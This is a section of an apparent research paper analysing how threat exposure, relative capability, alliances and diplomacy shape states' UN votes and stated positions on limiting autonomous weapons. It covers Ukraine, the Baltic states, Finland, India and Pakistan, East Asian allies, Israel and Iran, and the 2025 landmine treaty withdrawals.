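### Votes, lists and ratifications

All these results depend on what counts as support. *Determinants of International Arms Control Ratification*, a paper by the economist Agnes Brender, uses ratification as its outcome. Ratification is harder to fake than a vote because it creates legal obligations. But a government can support a treaty for years without ratifying it. Colombia backed and signed the Arms Trade Treaty but had not ratified it by 2022, because peace negotiations took priority and the Constitutional Court had rejected the first attempt on procedural grounds. Risse cites this as a reason to prefer votes. There is also no treaty on autonomous weapons to ratify,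 so for now researchers have to choose between votes and lists of stated positions.

The lists of supporting countries come from campaigners, and what they count has changed. In late 2019, Stop Killer Robots' *new european poll shows 73 favour banning killer robots* counted 30 countries that had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, two more than a year earlier. The current list counts governments that favour a binding instrument, which need not ban much. Nearly a hundred of them were not on the 2019 list. A model fitted to that older list treats them all as non-supporters, like Russia, although many had not yet stated a position. Its results therefore partly reflect which governments take up a cause early.

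The same confusion appears in Fleck's (2026) report, *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons*, which describes a later version of the campaign's tally (127 countries in favour, 53 unclear and 12 against) as a count of support for a ban. Anyone who used those figures as data on a ban would credit many governments with a stricter position than they hold.

Public opinion is even harder to include. Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* covered 26 countries in 2018, far too few for a model of the whole UN. Its country results also cast some doubt on the idea that governments follow their voters. In South Korea 74% of respondents opposed the weapons, and in Turkey 78% did, but both governments resist a binding instrument.

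### Twelve opponents are very few

With 12 opponents among 192 countries, a study could easily miss even a strong effect. Suppose that 48 countries, a quarter of the total, count as exposed to a threat, and that exposure doubles a government's chance of being an opponent from 5% to 10%. On average, there would be 12 opponents, about five of them exposed, compared with three if exposure made no difference. A simple one-sided test at the usual 5% level would require at least six exposed opponents for a statistically significant result, which would happen only about one time in three.

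The result would also depend on how individual countries are classified. In this example, the probability of finding six or more exposed opponents by chance is 4.9%, and the probability of finding five or more is 15%. Reclassifying one opponent's exposure is enough to make a statistically significant result insignificant, and several cases are doubtful. The United Kingdom, for instance, has no hostile neighbour but has a long-running confrontation with Russia. The list of opponents is also open to question, since it leaves out Türkiye.

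Statisticians often advise having about ten cases of the rarer outcome for every predictor in a model, though they disagree on the exact number. By that rule, a model of which states support a ban can include three predictors, because there are 30 supporters, and a model of which states oppose it can include only one predictor, because there are 12 opponents. Comparing threat, alliances, industry, wealth and regime type requires at least five predictors.

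Overlap between the predictors makes this worse. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons (India, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are among the twelve opponents, compared with only six of the other 183 countries. This gap is far larger than any plausible measure of threat is likely to produce, and it is in line with Risse's result on nuclear weapons. But nuclear-armed states also tend to have dangerous rivals and advanced arms industries. Pakistan would help most in separating these factors, since it has nuclear weapons and a rival yet wants prohibitions, but it is a single country.

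Countries also do not decide their positions independently. Risse's model gives each country its own baseline to account for the same government voting many times, but it treats different governments as independent, a simplification he acknowledges. If the positions of n governments have a correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For the 27 EU members and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Controlling for EU membership removes the members' shared average but not the correlation within smaller groups that consult one another, such as the Baltic states. When these correlations are strong and widespread enough, a data set of 135,868 votes can contain much less evidence than its size suggests.

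Finally, both studies use data from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the mass use of small drones that followed. Risse's voting data end in 2016, and the list Rosendorf used had about 30 names. A null result from a period when few European governments expected to fight a war is not strong evidence about how they behave when they expect one.

### What a regression on the recent votes would need

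The plenary votes of 2023, 2024 and 2025 are the obvious data for a new study. Of the 528 votes cast, 46 were abstentions or votes against. Eight governments (Belarus, China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) abstained or voted against every year, accounting for 24 of the 46, so three years of data are much less than three times as informative as one. The other 22 came from 18 governments, most of which voted yes at least once, and a study could use these to examine what makes a government change its vote.

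Researchers would first have to decide how to score an abstention. The 2024 text included the disputed consultations in New York. Under Risse's scheme, a coder who judged that the text plainly strengthened arms control would give Poland and the Baltic states 0.5 for abstaining, while a coder who thought the consultations might put off a genuine supporter would give them 1, the same as Austria. With the second coding, the apparent effect of living near Russia would shrink to almost nothing. Researchers should therefore publish results under both codings and use the separate votes on paragraphs where country-level records are available.

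Researchers would also need a measure of danger that changes from year to year, such as casualties, incursions or troop deployments, rather than a border or a rivalry that has lasted since 1950. Governments' published threat assessments also change, and they come closer to what leaders fear. Risse measured objective threat and notes that some rivalries may not make anyone feel threatened. Researchers should choose their measure before looking at which states abstained.

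The model should let the effect of threat depend on what a state can build or buy, and on whether its rival is ahead. Glaser's argument and Rosendorf's findings both suggest that threat pushes states with and without the weapon in opposite directions. A model with one coefficient for threat would average the two effects. Drone production and imports would measure capacity better than national wealth does, and they would also test the role of industry better than the list of the hundred largest firms does.

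Adding votes on landmine and cluster munitions resolutions, which have other sponsors, would enlarge the sample. Austria led every autonomous weapons resolution from 2023 to 2025, so those votes alone cannot be used to test whether support depends on the sponsor. The added votes would also help to test whether threat exposure affects a state's position only when a limit requires the state to give something up.

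With so few dissenters, ordinary regression tends to exaggerate effects. Penalized regression, which pulls estimates towards zero when they depend on a handful of cases, would be safer. A permutation test would help account for countries that act in blocs. The researcher shuffles the exposure labels among blocs thousands of times and counts how often chance produces a pattern as strong as the real one. The model should treat absence as a separate outcome, because a government that wants to offend nobody may prefer to miss the vote.

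Forecasting what the 53 governments that have not taken a clear position will decide would be a harder test than any of these. Researchers could fit a model to the other 139 and publish its forecast for each government before the expert group's negotiations of 2027 and 2028 prompt some of the 53 to choose.

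## Countries whose exposure rose: Ukraine and NATO's eastern flank

Comparing a country with its own past leaves far fewer other explanations for its position than comparing it with another country, because its geography, neighbours and most of its history stay the same while the danger changes. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 makes such a comparison possible. It put Ukraine in a war for its survival and made an attack much easier to imagine for NATO's eastern flank, the members nearest to Russia, Belarus and Ukraine.

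The Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons all came after the invasion, so the earlier record consists of statements and the lists that campaigners compiled from them. Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Finland were not among the thirty countries that had called for a ban by late 2019. So the invasion did not turn any of the seven against a ban they had supported.

### Ukraine's position

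Ukraine also has no safe period to use as a baseline, because the CCW's talks on autonomous weapons began in May 2014, two months after Russia annexed Crimea and a month after fighting broke out in eastern Ukraine. The 2022 invasion raised a threat that was already high.

In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Eleven months later Ukraine voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. The resolution only requested governments' views, so the vote was consistent with Fedorov's statement but is very weak evidence of Ukraine's weapons plans.

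Ukraine wants autonomy mostly because of jamming. An ordinary small attack drone sends video to its pilot and takes steering commands by radio. The link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low, far from the pilot and close to any jammer that protects the target. One remedy is a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone, which defeats jamming but limits range and can snag. The other is software that fixes on the image of a vehicle the pilot has picked on the screen and steers the drone into it, even if the link drops. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists operation without a constant link among the attractions of autonomous weapons, and adds that they could make up for a shortage of frontline troops, which Ukraine also has.

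The rules under discussion in Geneva would probably not restrict a drone that only finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot has chosen, because it would fall under the exemption in the expert group's working characterization. The evidence from Ukraine is thinner for drones that choose their own targets. In *Russia, United States expected to oppose placing limits on autonomous weapons*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, pointed to media accounts of early use of fully autonomous systems there. Creutz makes a weaker claim, finding it increasingly evident that human oversight is shrinking in some weapons now in use.

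Ukraine is more likely to need full autonomy soon in air defence. Russia can send hundreds of long-range drones in a night, and Ukraine launches small interceptor drones against them. An interceptor that found and struck its own targets within a set area would fall under the working characterization. But its targets carry no people, and an air-defence crew could usually meet conditions on the type of target, the area and the duration. Those conditions would be harder to meet with a drone that spends hours behind the front looking for vehicles or soldiers. Ukraine would lose some military capability if it had to give up such drones, and probably more than Russia would, because it has fewer people to send instead.

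Ukraine would also gain more than almost any other country from limits that Russia obeyed, but it has little reason to expect Russia to obey them. In the earlier calculation, B and C are both large for Ukraine and p is small, so the theory predicts that Ukraine will be reluctant to accept a limit in practice, whatever its government thinks of the idea.

In 2024 Ukraine abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution and did not explain why in its own name. According to Reaching Critical Will, it did explain its votes that year on the 1925 protocol against poison gas, on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and on a Russian-sponsored resolution about strengthening arms control treaties, where Ukraine itself had demanded the vote. Ukraine speaks up in the First Committee when it wants to make a point about Russia, and it did not do so on autonomous weapons. This is weak evidence that the choice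 of forum or the wording of the resolution bothered Ukraine more than the idea of limits did.

By the following autumn, Ukraine was no longer among the abstainers. A few weeks before the 2025 plenary vote, it had also signed a working paper that the European Union (2025) submitted to the CCW's annual meeting with Norway, Georgia, Moldova and others. The paper called the CCW and its protocols an essential part of humanitarian law and urged more states to join. Ukraine's signature is better evidence of its diplomacy than of its position on drones, because it hopes to join the EU and has good reasons to sign EU papers.

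The only evidence of Ukraine's position at the November 2026 Review Conference is a second-hand report that it was willing to have a protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) uses the phrase "expressed support or willingness", which could mean that a government wanted a protocol or would merely tolerate one, and gives no Ukrainian reasons. The position carried little risk and helped to isolate Russia.

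Ukraine therefore ended the period slightly more favourable to limits than it began, even as its army came to rely more on drones. If the threat had been pushing it away from limits, Ukraine should have become less favourable to them.

### What the eastern flank said about its abstentions

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania also abstained in 2024, and none of them explained its vote in its own name. Iran, Pakistan, South Africa, France, India, Egypt, China, Türkiye and Israel explained theirs, and the United States spoke for a group of states that Reaching Critical Will does not name. Some of the five may have belonged to that group, but the United States voted yes that year, so its statement cannot fully explain their abstentions.

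The five might never have had to take a position if Russia and Israel had not requested the votes on this draft. A draft passes without a vote when nobody requests one, as many did that year.

The votes on single paragraphs show more clearly which passages states objected to, although the published totals do not identify the states. In the plenary, 19 to 21 states abstained on each of five consecutive paragraphs, including the one on consultations in New York. Nine abstained on the paragraph before these five and eight on the one after. The only other paragraph with as many abstentions was the one on the Secretary-General's treaty calls. With 15 states abstaining on the resolution as a whole, the eastern-flank governments were probably among those that objected to these passages.

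Ukraine and the five flank states did not object to every UN text about AI and war. In the same session, the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military uses of AI, which asked governments for their views. The plenary vote was 159 to 2, with 5 abstentions, so the six states cannot all have abstained.

Poland's complaint about other forums, made in the First Committee in 2023, is still the clearest public reason any of the five has given. That year Poland also joined the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada in proposing draft articles to the expert group. The articles would have turned existing humanitarian law into specific rules for autonomous weapons. So Poland was willing to write rules, as long as they stayed close to existing law and governments wrote them in Geneva.

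So the stated reasons and the paragraph votes suggest that the forum was the main objection and the treaty language a secondary one. The 2025 text fits this. Stop Killer Robots (2025) complained that it was "a modest approach" meant to show support for the expert group, and only Poland among the five abstained that year.

None of them publicly cited Russia as a reason for the abstention. This is hard to interpret, because open criticism of Russia can set off a procedural dispute that stalls the forum they want to protect. In September 2026, at the meeting to prepare the Review Conference, Russia's delegate objected to observers who make "accusatory, politicized statements" against member states and gave 2022 and 2023 as bad examples, according to the UN transcript. The dates suggest the delegate meant criticism of the invasion. Russia then agreed to the rules of procedure only on condition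 that observers, a category that includes the European Union, made no such accusations. Several EU members deliver much of their message through the EU's statement, as Austria and Germany both noted at the same meeting.

### The mine ban and cluster munitions

The same governments were willing to talk about Russia when the subject was landmines. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 commits its parties never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed the freedom to choose new weapons and solutions. Finland's government announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said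 that Finland faced no immediate military threat but that Russia was a long-term danger to all of Europe.

| State | 2024 vote on autonomous weapons | Mine ban: parliament's vote | Mine ban: position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Abstained | 16 April 2025 | Out since 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Abstained | 8 May 2025 | Out since 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | Abstained | 4 June 2025 | Out since 27 December 2025 |
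| Finland | Yes | 19 June 2025 | Out since 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Abstained | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | Out since 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Abstained | — | Declared a suspension in July 2025 |
| Romania | Abstained | — | Did not join the withdrawals of 2025 |
| Norway | Yes | — | Said in 2025 that it would stay |

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans shells and bombs that scatter many small explosives. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, making Lithuania the first state to leave the treaty. Lithuanian officials argued that Russia was using these weapons and that Lithuania should not deny itself the same option. Estonia, Latvia, Poland, Finland and Romania had never joined the convention.

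President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on leaving the mine ban convention on 29 June 2025. Ukraine complained that it had promised not to use mines while Russia was laying them on an enormous scale. Under the convention, a withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the state is at war then, when the war ends. In July Ukraine therefore notified the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention has no provision for suspension, and its parties promise not to use mines "under any circumstances". Under its terms, Ukraine remains a party for as long as the war lasts.

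### Five withdrawals and one adversary

These withdrawals are the best evidence so far that a threat can turn governments against a limit on weapons. The governments had accepted the limit in calmer times, gave it up when they felt less safe, and explained their reasons.

The five withdrawals are not separate pieces of evidence, however, because four of the governments announced their decision in a single statement, the fifth followed two weeks later, and all five had the same enemy in mind. By the formula for governments that move together, five decisions with a correlation of 0.9 carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Norway's decision to stay is more informative than another withdrawal would be, because Norway also borders Russia. It may have stayed because that border is short and lies in the far north.

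Two changes may explain why the ministers acted three years after the invasion. In 2023 Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive, and every army in the region saw what mines could still do. Then the American administration that took office in January 2025 made help from Washington look less certain. The first change raised the value of mines (C in the earlier calculation), and the second made it worse to be the only side to hold back (L). Either could have tipped the decision even if Russia had been no more likely to attack than in 2022.

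Drawing conclusions about autonomous weapons is a bigger step. Russia is outside the mine ban, so p, the chance that the limit binds the rival, was zero. The formula then reduces to −C − L, and more danger can only lower its value. Only considerations outside the formula, such as reputation and concern for civilians, had kept these countries in the treaty. The autonomous weapons talks include Russia, and a protocol could in principle bind it, so a threatened government might have something to gain. After Russia's conduct in November 2026, though, the Estonian or Polish government could reasonably put p near zero for such a protocol too. If it did, how it treated the mine ban would be a good guide to how it would treat a finished autonomous weapons treaty.

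Leaving a treaty damages a government's reputation, so a government needs a strong motive to do it, whereas declining to start one by abstaining does almost no damage. The mine ban also requires a departing state to explain its reasons in full, while a state that abstains has no such duty. This rule, rather than any difference in how the governments felt, partly explains why they spoke so openly about Russia when discussing mines but not when discussing autonomous weapons.

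Ukraine's legal trouble may matter for future limits on autonomous weapons. Under a similar clause in the CCW, a party that denounces a protocol stays bound for a year or, if it is at war when that year ends, until the war is over. A sixth protocol on autonomous weapons would presumably work the same way. A government that expects to be invaded therefore has a reason to be cautious about joining, even if it likes the rules, because it could not leave once the invasion came.

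The comparison with mines also depends on timing, because governments find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies rely on it. In 1899 they agreed to ban bombing from balloons for five years, partly because balloons were so inaccurate. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, after the invention of the aeroplane, most governments did not ratify it. Countries on the eastern flank are fairly relaxed about talks on autonomous weapons, but that could change in the same way once their armies depend on these weapons. Ukraine is some evidence against this, since it has more experience with such drones than any of its neighbours and was reportedly open to a protocol.

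Whether the enemy can commit itself also matters. *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors* (Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, 2016) examines anti-personnel mines in civil wars. Rebel groups cannot join the Mine Ban Convention, but they can sign a pledge drawn up by Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation. The study modelled the choices of governments and rebels as a game, and its evidence supported the idea that the two sides' commitments depend on each other. This result transfers only loosely to a border between states, but the eastern flank seems to fit the pattern. States there committed themselves to the mine ban, Russia never did, and several of them eventually abandoned the commitment.

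### Why Finland voted yes

Finland is the hardest of these countries to explain by threat exposure alone. It voted for the 2024 resolution despite its long border with Russia. It published no explanation of that vote, so its reasons have to be inferred from its other actions.

Finland's vote was not due to a lack of fear, since within five months its government had decided to bring back landmines because of Russia. Finland also hadn't started from a different idea of the weapons than its neighbours. In 2018 it and Estonia submitted a joint working paper to the expert group on how to categorise autonomous weapons from a technical and legal point of view, but six years later the two countries voted differently.

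One possible reason is manpower. Finland kept conscription after the Cold War and can field a wartime force of about 280,000, far more than Estonia or Latvia could. Machines that replace soldiers are worth less to a country with that many trained reservists. This might explain why Finland differs from Estonia, but not why it differs from Poland, which has one of the largest armies in NATO.

Finland's ties to its Nordic neighbors are a better explanation for its vote. The Nordic countries all voted yes in 2024, including Norway, the only other one that borders Russia. The three Baltic states have also changed their positions together. If governments settle their votes within these small groups, that would explain both Finland's yes and Estonia's abstention. But this explanation rests on only two groups, and nobody has published an account of their diplomats' discussions.

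The Nordic countries were also all among the 42 states that called for negotiations in September 2025, Creutz reports. According to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, the statement's wording was "negotiations on an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

Two months earlier, on 10 July, Finland had given notice that it was withdrawing from the mine ban. It had joined only in 2012 and then destroyed more than a million mines that its army had planned to use along the eastern border. The chair's draft would not have made Finland give up anything comparable, so Finland could support talks about it while preparing to buy mines again.

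## Threatened states that disagree with each other

Finland and Estonia fear the same neighbour but voted differently in 2024. The sharpest disagreement among threatened states is between two that fear each other. Danger alone cannot explain why governments in similar danger disagree, so comparing such pairs is a way to look for other causes.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, both have nuclear weapons, and for four days in May 2025 they attacked each other with missiles and drones. Pakistan wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and India does not.

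Pakistan was one of the first governments to ask for limits on autonomous weapons. In the *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*, which its UN mission in Geneva published before the CCW's 2016 Review Conference, Pakistan said that it had "consistently called for a pre-emptive ban" and that states already developing such weapons should stop producing them at once. It has since moderated this demand, asking in the later *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* for a CCW protocol that prohibits some systems and regulates others.

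Pakistan set out that protocol in its 2024 reply to the United Nations. The protocol would ban developing, producing, stockpiling or using weapons that apply force without human control. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, away from concentrations of civilians, and a person would have to be able to stop them at every stage.

The reply is also unusually frank about security. Pakistan argued that a government that risks none of its own soldiers will use force more readily, and that fighting at machine speed leaves no time to calm a crisis. It was especially worried about regions with "a history of accidental launch incidents". It did not name India, which accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022. Pakistan also mentioned targeted killings on foreign soil, which it had accused India of four months before the reply.

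India's reply in the same collection emphasised the technology's benefits. India warned against stigmatising tools that could reduce poverty and thought they might improve compliance with the laws of war. It opposed parallel forums or sets of rules. *The Political Landscape* adds that India has called a binding instrument "premature" and worried that it would widen the "technology gap" between states. But India endorsed the expert group's 2023 conclusions, under which states should, when necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets, area and time of operation. The two governments are therefore closer on the use of these weapons than their positions on a treaty suggest, but much further apart on whether anyone may develop them.

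| State | Main threat | Capability against rival | Ally | Arms industry | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Pakistan, China | Ahead of Pakistan, behind China | No treaty ally | Large and growing | Opposes a binding instrument |
| Pakistan | India | Behind | Defence pact with Saudi Arabia; China is main arms supplier | Smaller; builds some drones | Wants a binding protocol |

Fear of falling behind a stronger rival explains Pakistan's position well. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India spent nearly nine times as much as Pakistan on its armed forces in 2024, and Pakistan could not win an arms race at that ratio. Since 2009 Pakistan has also blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, because the treaty would leave India with what Pakistan regards as a larger stockpile. Pakistan's support for a limit therefore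 depends on whether it would preserve an Indian lead or might prevent one. Glaser's argument predicts this behaviour, which is evidence against the idea that Pakistan simply likes arms control.

But India also has a stronger rival in China, which spends more than three times as much on its forces, and India shows no interest in a treaty that might restrain Chinese autonomous weapons. So being weaker than a rival does not by itself make a government want limits. Perhaps India expects to catch up and fears that a treaty would stop it before it does. Another possible reason is Risse's finding that smaller states facing a major power support limits less. He counts China, but not India, as a major power.

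An ambition to produce autonomous weapons explains India's position better than Pakistan's. *The Political Landscape* mentions partnerships with manufacturers such as Adani Defence and Aerospace, and India's complaint about stigma is one that a government with an industry to protect would make. Pakistan also builds drones and buys them from China and Türkiye, but the protocol it proposes would let it keep those that a person controls. Its change from supporting a complete ban to supporting a two-tier protocol suited its growing access to drones, but many other supporters of a treaty made the same change, so it is poor evidence of Pakistan's own motives.

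Diplomatic habit explains India's votes. According to a 2017 United Nations record, the expert group's first chair was an Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, and India has defended the group's authority ever since. India voted no in 2023 and abstained in 2024, but in December 2025, seven months after the fighting with Pakistan, it neither voted no nor abstained. If fear of Pakistan had driven its votes, India should have become more hostile to limits that year. The removal of the New York consultations from the text is a likelier cause of the change, as it was for the Baltic states.

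### Three American allies in East Asia

The Philippines, Japan and South Korea all have defence treaties with the United States and face a dangerous neighbour. All three voted for the 2024 resolution, but they clearly disagreed in their replies to the UN.

The Philippines wanted a binding CCW protocol. It started from the principle that human dignity is inviolable and that machines must never treat people as mere data. But it also asked for a clear line between autonomous weapons and autonomous defences. It argued that automatic anti-aircraft and missile-defence systems only launch interceptors at incoming objects.

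Jervis's reasoning predicts this wish to exempt short-range defences, and it makes sense for an archipelago that has to worry about Chinese missiles and could not build its own long-range drone force. The working characterization of September 2026 contains no such exemption, yet the Philippines still asked for negotiations that month, which suggests that it preferred the exemption but did not require it.

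Japan accepted much of the substance of the proposed limits but did not want them to be legally binding. It said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, and it thought nobody should be allowed to. It also favoured limits on targets, duration and area, and mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. But it said the talks should produce "not legally binding provisions, but rather effective rules", and that in a "challenging security environment" effectiveness depended on consensus and on the participation of technologically advanced states. A rule that bound Japan and not China would be the worst result for Japan, so it is understandable that Japan cares most about who joins. It is less clear why a non-binding rule would restrain China any better. A likelier reason for Japan's preference is that it could drop a non-binding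 rule if China ignored it.

South Korea conceded the least and did not mention North Korea. It would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which existing law already prohibits, and it argued that human involvement is not always necessary to comply with humanitarian law.

| State | Main threat | Capability against rival | Ally | Arms industry | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | China at sea; insurgents | Far behind | United States | Very small | Wants a binding protocol; would exempt interceptors |
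| Japan | China, North Korea, Russia | Behind China, ahead of North Korea | United States | Large | Wants non-binding rules |
| South Korea | North Korea | Ahead in technology, fewer soldiers | United States | Large, exports heavily | Opposes a binding instrument |

The Philippines differs from Japan and South Korea in its industry and its supply of soldiers, not in its threat or its ally. Japan wrote in its reply that weapons with some human involvement could save labour and manpower, with "significant benefits for security". In September 2026, none of the 23 delegations made this argument about a shortage of soldiers. South Korea's forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025 because there are too few young men to conscript, and Japan's have missed their recruiting targets for years. The Philippines has a young population and no such shortage. It also has less money for autonomous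 weapons, so its position might change if they became much cheaper than patrol ships.

### Israel, Iran and the Arab states

Israel has been under attack from several directions since October 2023 and has one of the most advanced arms industries in the world. In its reply to the UN, it maintained that existing law is sufficient and denied that international law requires human control. It also objected to judging a weapon by its capabilities without considering how an army will use it. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) puts Israel with Russia and the United States among the "traditionalists", who see no need for new law. A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), also named the three as big arms producers that opposed binding rules.

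Israel's votes have not closely tracked the level of threat it faced. It abstained in December 2023, two months after the Hamas attack, and again in December 2024, after more than a year of fighting on several fronts. It first voted no in December 2025, after a ceasefire in Gaza. The United States switched from yes to no in the same vote.

Iran abstained in all three plenary votes, including the one held six months after Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. It did not reply to the UN in 2024. In October 2026 it was not among the five states that voted no, and in November it reportedly expressed support or willingness for a protocol. By then it had been through another war. American forces hit over a thousand Iranian targets on its opening day, according to the Guardian, as summarised by Bot Mutiny.

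Iran's support for limits can be explained without assuming that losing to a better-equipped enemy taught it their value. Iran has long stayed outside the CCW, so a protocol would not bind it unless it chose to join. Its best-known drone, the Shahed, flies in its original form to coordinates that the crew loads before launch, so it would probably fall outside the working characterization. A protocol would therefore restrict little of Iran's present arsenal.

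A protocol might not restrict Iran's enemies much either. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) distinguishes between autonomous weapons, which it says are in use in places such as Ukraine, and military AI more broadly, which reports have linked to harm to civilians in Gaza and Iran. Software that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person orders each strike. A protocol would therefore protect Iran and the Palestinians less than their experience of AI in war might suggest, though they could still want to limit whatever Israel builds next.

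Most Arab governments favour limits. Of the 21 Arab League members with a vote in the Assembly, 19 supported the 2024 resolution, while Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's roll call. Egypt called for a ban in 2014. In 2024 it supported a binding two-tier instrument, and according to Automated Decision Research it also wanted help for developing countries to build capacity and opposed "discriminatory controls". Egypt seems to worry as much about a treaty that reserves the technology for rich countries as about the weapons themselves. It has signed the CCW but never ratified it, and on the last day of the Review Conference its delegates shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members.

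| State | Main threat | Capability against rival | Ally | Arms industry | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Iran and armed groups allied with it | Ahead | United States (no defence treaty) | Large, exports heavily | Opposes a binding instrument |
| Iran | Israel, United States | Behind | No treaty ally; Russia is a partner | Makes and exports drones | Abstained 2023–2025; reportedly open to a protocol |
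| Egypt | Wars in Gaza, Libya and Sudan | Behind Israel, with which it is at peace | United States (military aid) | Medium, mostly state-owned | Wants a binding instrument |
| State of Palestine | Israel | Almost none | None | None | Called for a ban by 2019 |

The State of Palestine has no vote in the General Assembly but is a full party to the CCW, where it could block a decision as easily as Russia can. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists Palestine among the speakers in the debate on autonomous weapons, along with Iraq for the Arab Group. Palestine would give up nothing under a treaty, which is enough to explain its support.

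The exceptions among the Arab states are more informative. Saudi Arabia has abstained every year, and it wants to spend half its military budget at home by 2030. Ambition to produce weapons may not explain its abstentions, though, because the United Arab Emirates already makes loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target, and it moved from abstaining to voting yes. Syria abstained in December 2024, six days before the fall of Bashar al-Assad, whom Russia and Iran had kept in power. A year later it was no longer among the abstainers. This change had more to do with who governed in Damascus than with any drop in the threat from outside, since Israel had bombed Syria heavily and occupied more of its territory in the meantime.

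### Governments fighting armed groups at home

For some governments, the most likely attacker is inside the country. Risse found that states in civil wars vote slightly more often for limits on conventional weapons, and one would expect these states to say they want to keep autonomous weapons away from rebels. Colombia is a good case to check because it was on the campaigners' 2019 list of countries calling for a ban, and armed groups there have begun attacking soldiers and police with explosives dropped from small drones.

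Colombia does not appear to give this as its reason. It sent no national reply to the UN in 2024. The 2023 Ibero-American declaration, which covers Colombia, mentions armed groups only to state that they too must be accountable for their actions. In September 2026 Colombia's delegate asked for negotiations and said nothing about the country's own war.

Other governments raised the risk from armed groups more directly, though briefly. The Philippines, which has fought communist and Islamist insurgents for decades, listed acquisition by armed groups among the threats that a protocol should address and proposed export controls on algorithms that identify targets. Such controls would do more to keep the technology from rebels than rules on how armies use it. Pakistan put proliferation to armed groups near the end of its security arguments, after the arms race. Honduras worried that such groups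 would tamper with the software of a state's own weapons.

Moldova, which has had a Russian-backed breakaway region since the early 1990s, also mentioned armed groups and asked for international mechanisms to monitor compliance, which few exposed states have done.

Fighting rebels can also be a reason to want autonomous weapons, as Russia suggested in 2023. Mali, which was fighting jihadists and separatists with Russian help, voted with Russia that December.

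| State | Main threat | Capability against rival | Ally | Arms industry | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Guerrillas and criminal groups | Army stronger; both sides use drones | United States (partner) | Small | Wants negotiations |
| Mali | Jihadists and separatists | Army stronger in the air, weak on the ground | Russia (partner) | Almost none | Voted no in 2023, yes in 2024 |

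Capability explains little of the disagreement between these two states, because neither is likely to build advanced autonomous weapons soon. Mali's dependence on Russia is consistent with its 2023 vote but not its 2024 vote, when it still relied on Russian fighters. Mali may not care much about the subject.

### What relative capability adds

Between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran, the stronger state opposes a treaty, while the weaker one wants a treaty or at least tolerates the idea. Glaser's argument implies a difference in this direction, whereas threat alone would put both states in each pair on the same side.

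Rosendorf's argument suggests a simpler measure, a state's own capacity to develop the weapons, which predicts positions almost as well. India, Israel, Japan and South Korea have this capacity, and all four oppose a binding instrument. The Philippines and the State of Palestine lack it, and both have called for limits. In its account of the November 2026 conference, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), also describes the countries that have the technology as reluctant to be bound.

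The two measures predict different positions for Japan, Pakistan and Iran. Japan is behind China but can build the weapons, and it opposes a treaty, as the simpler measure predicts. Pakistan and Iran both make armed drones but are more open to limits than their industries would suggest, which fits their position behind a stronger rival. The evidence on Iran is one second-hand phrase, so the evidence for relative capability comes mostly from Pakistan. Pakistan is a good example because it gave its reasons and its stance on fissile material follows the same logic.

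North Korea is a strong counterexample to the idea that the weaker rival favours limits. It is behind South Korea in nearly every conventional technology, but it opposes a binding instrument and has voted against the Assembly's resolutions since 2024. A search for rivals that disagree would miss the two Koreas because they agree. Pairs picked for their contrast can suggest why threatened governments differ, but they cannot show how common the pattern is. That would require listing all rival pairs and judging which side is ahead in each before looking up how the two governments voted.

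## Alliances and defence industries

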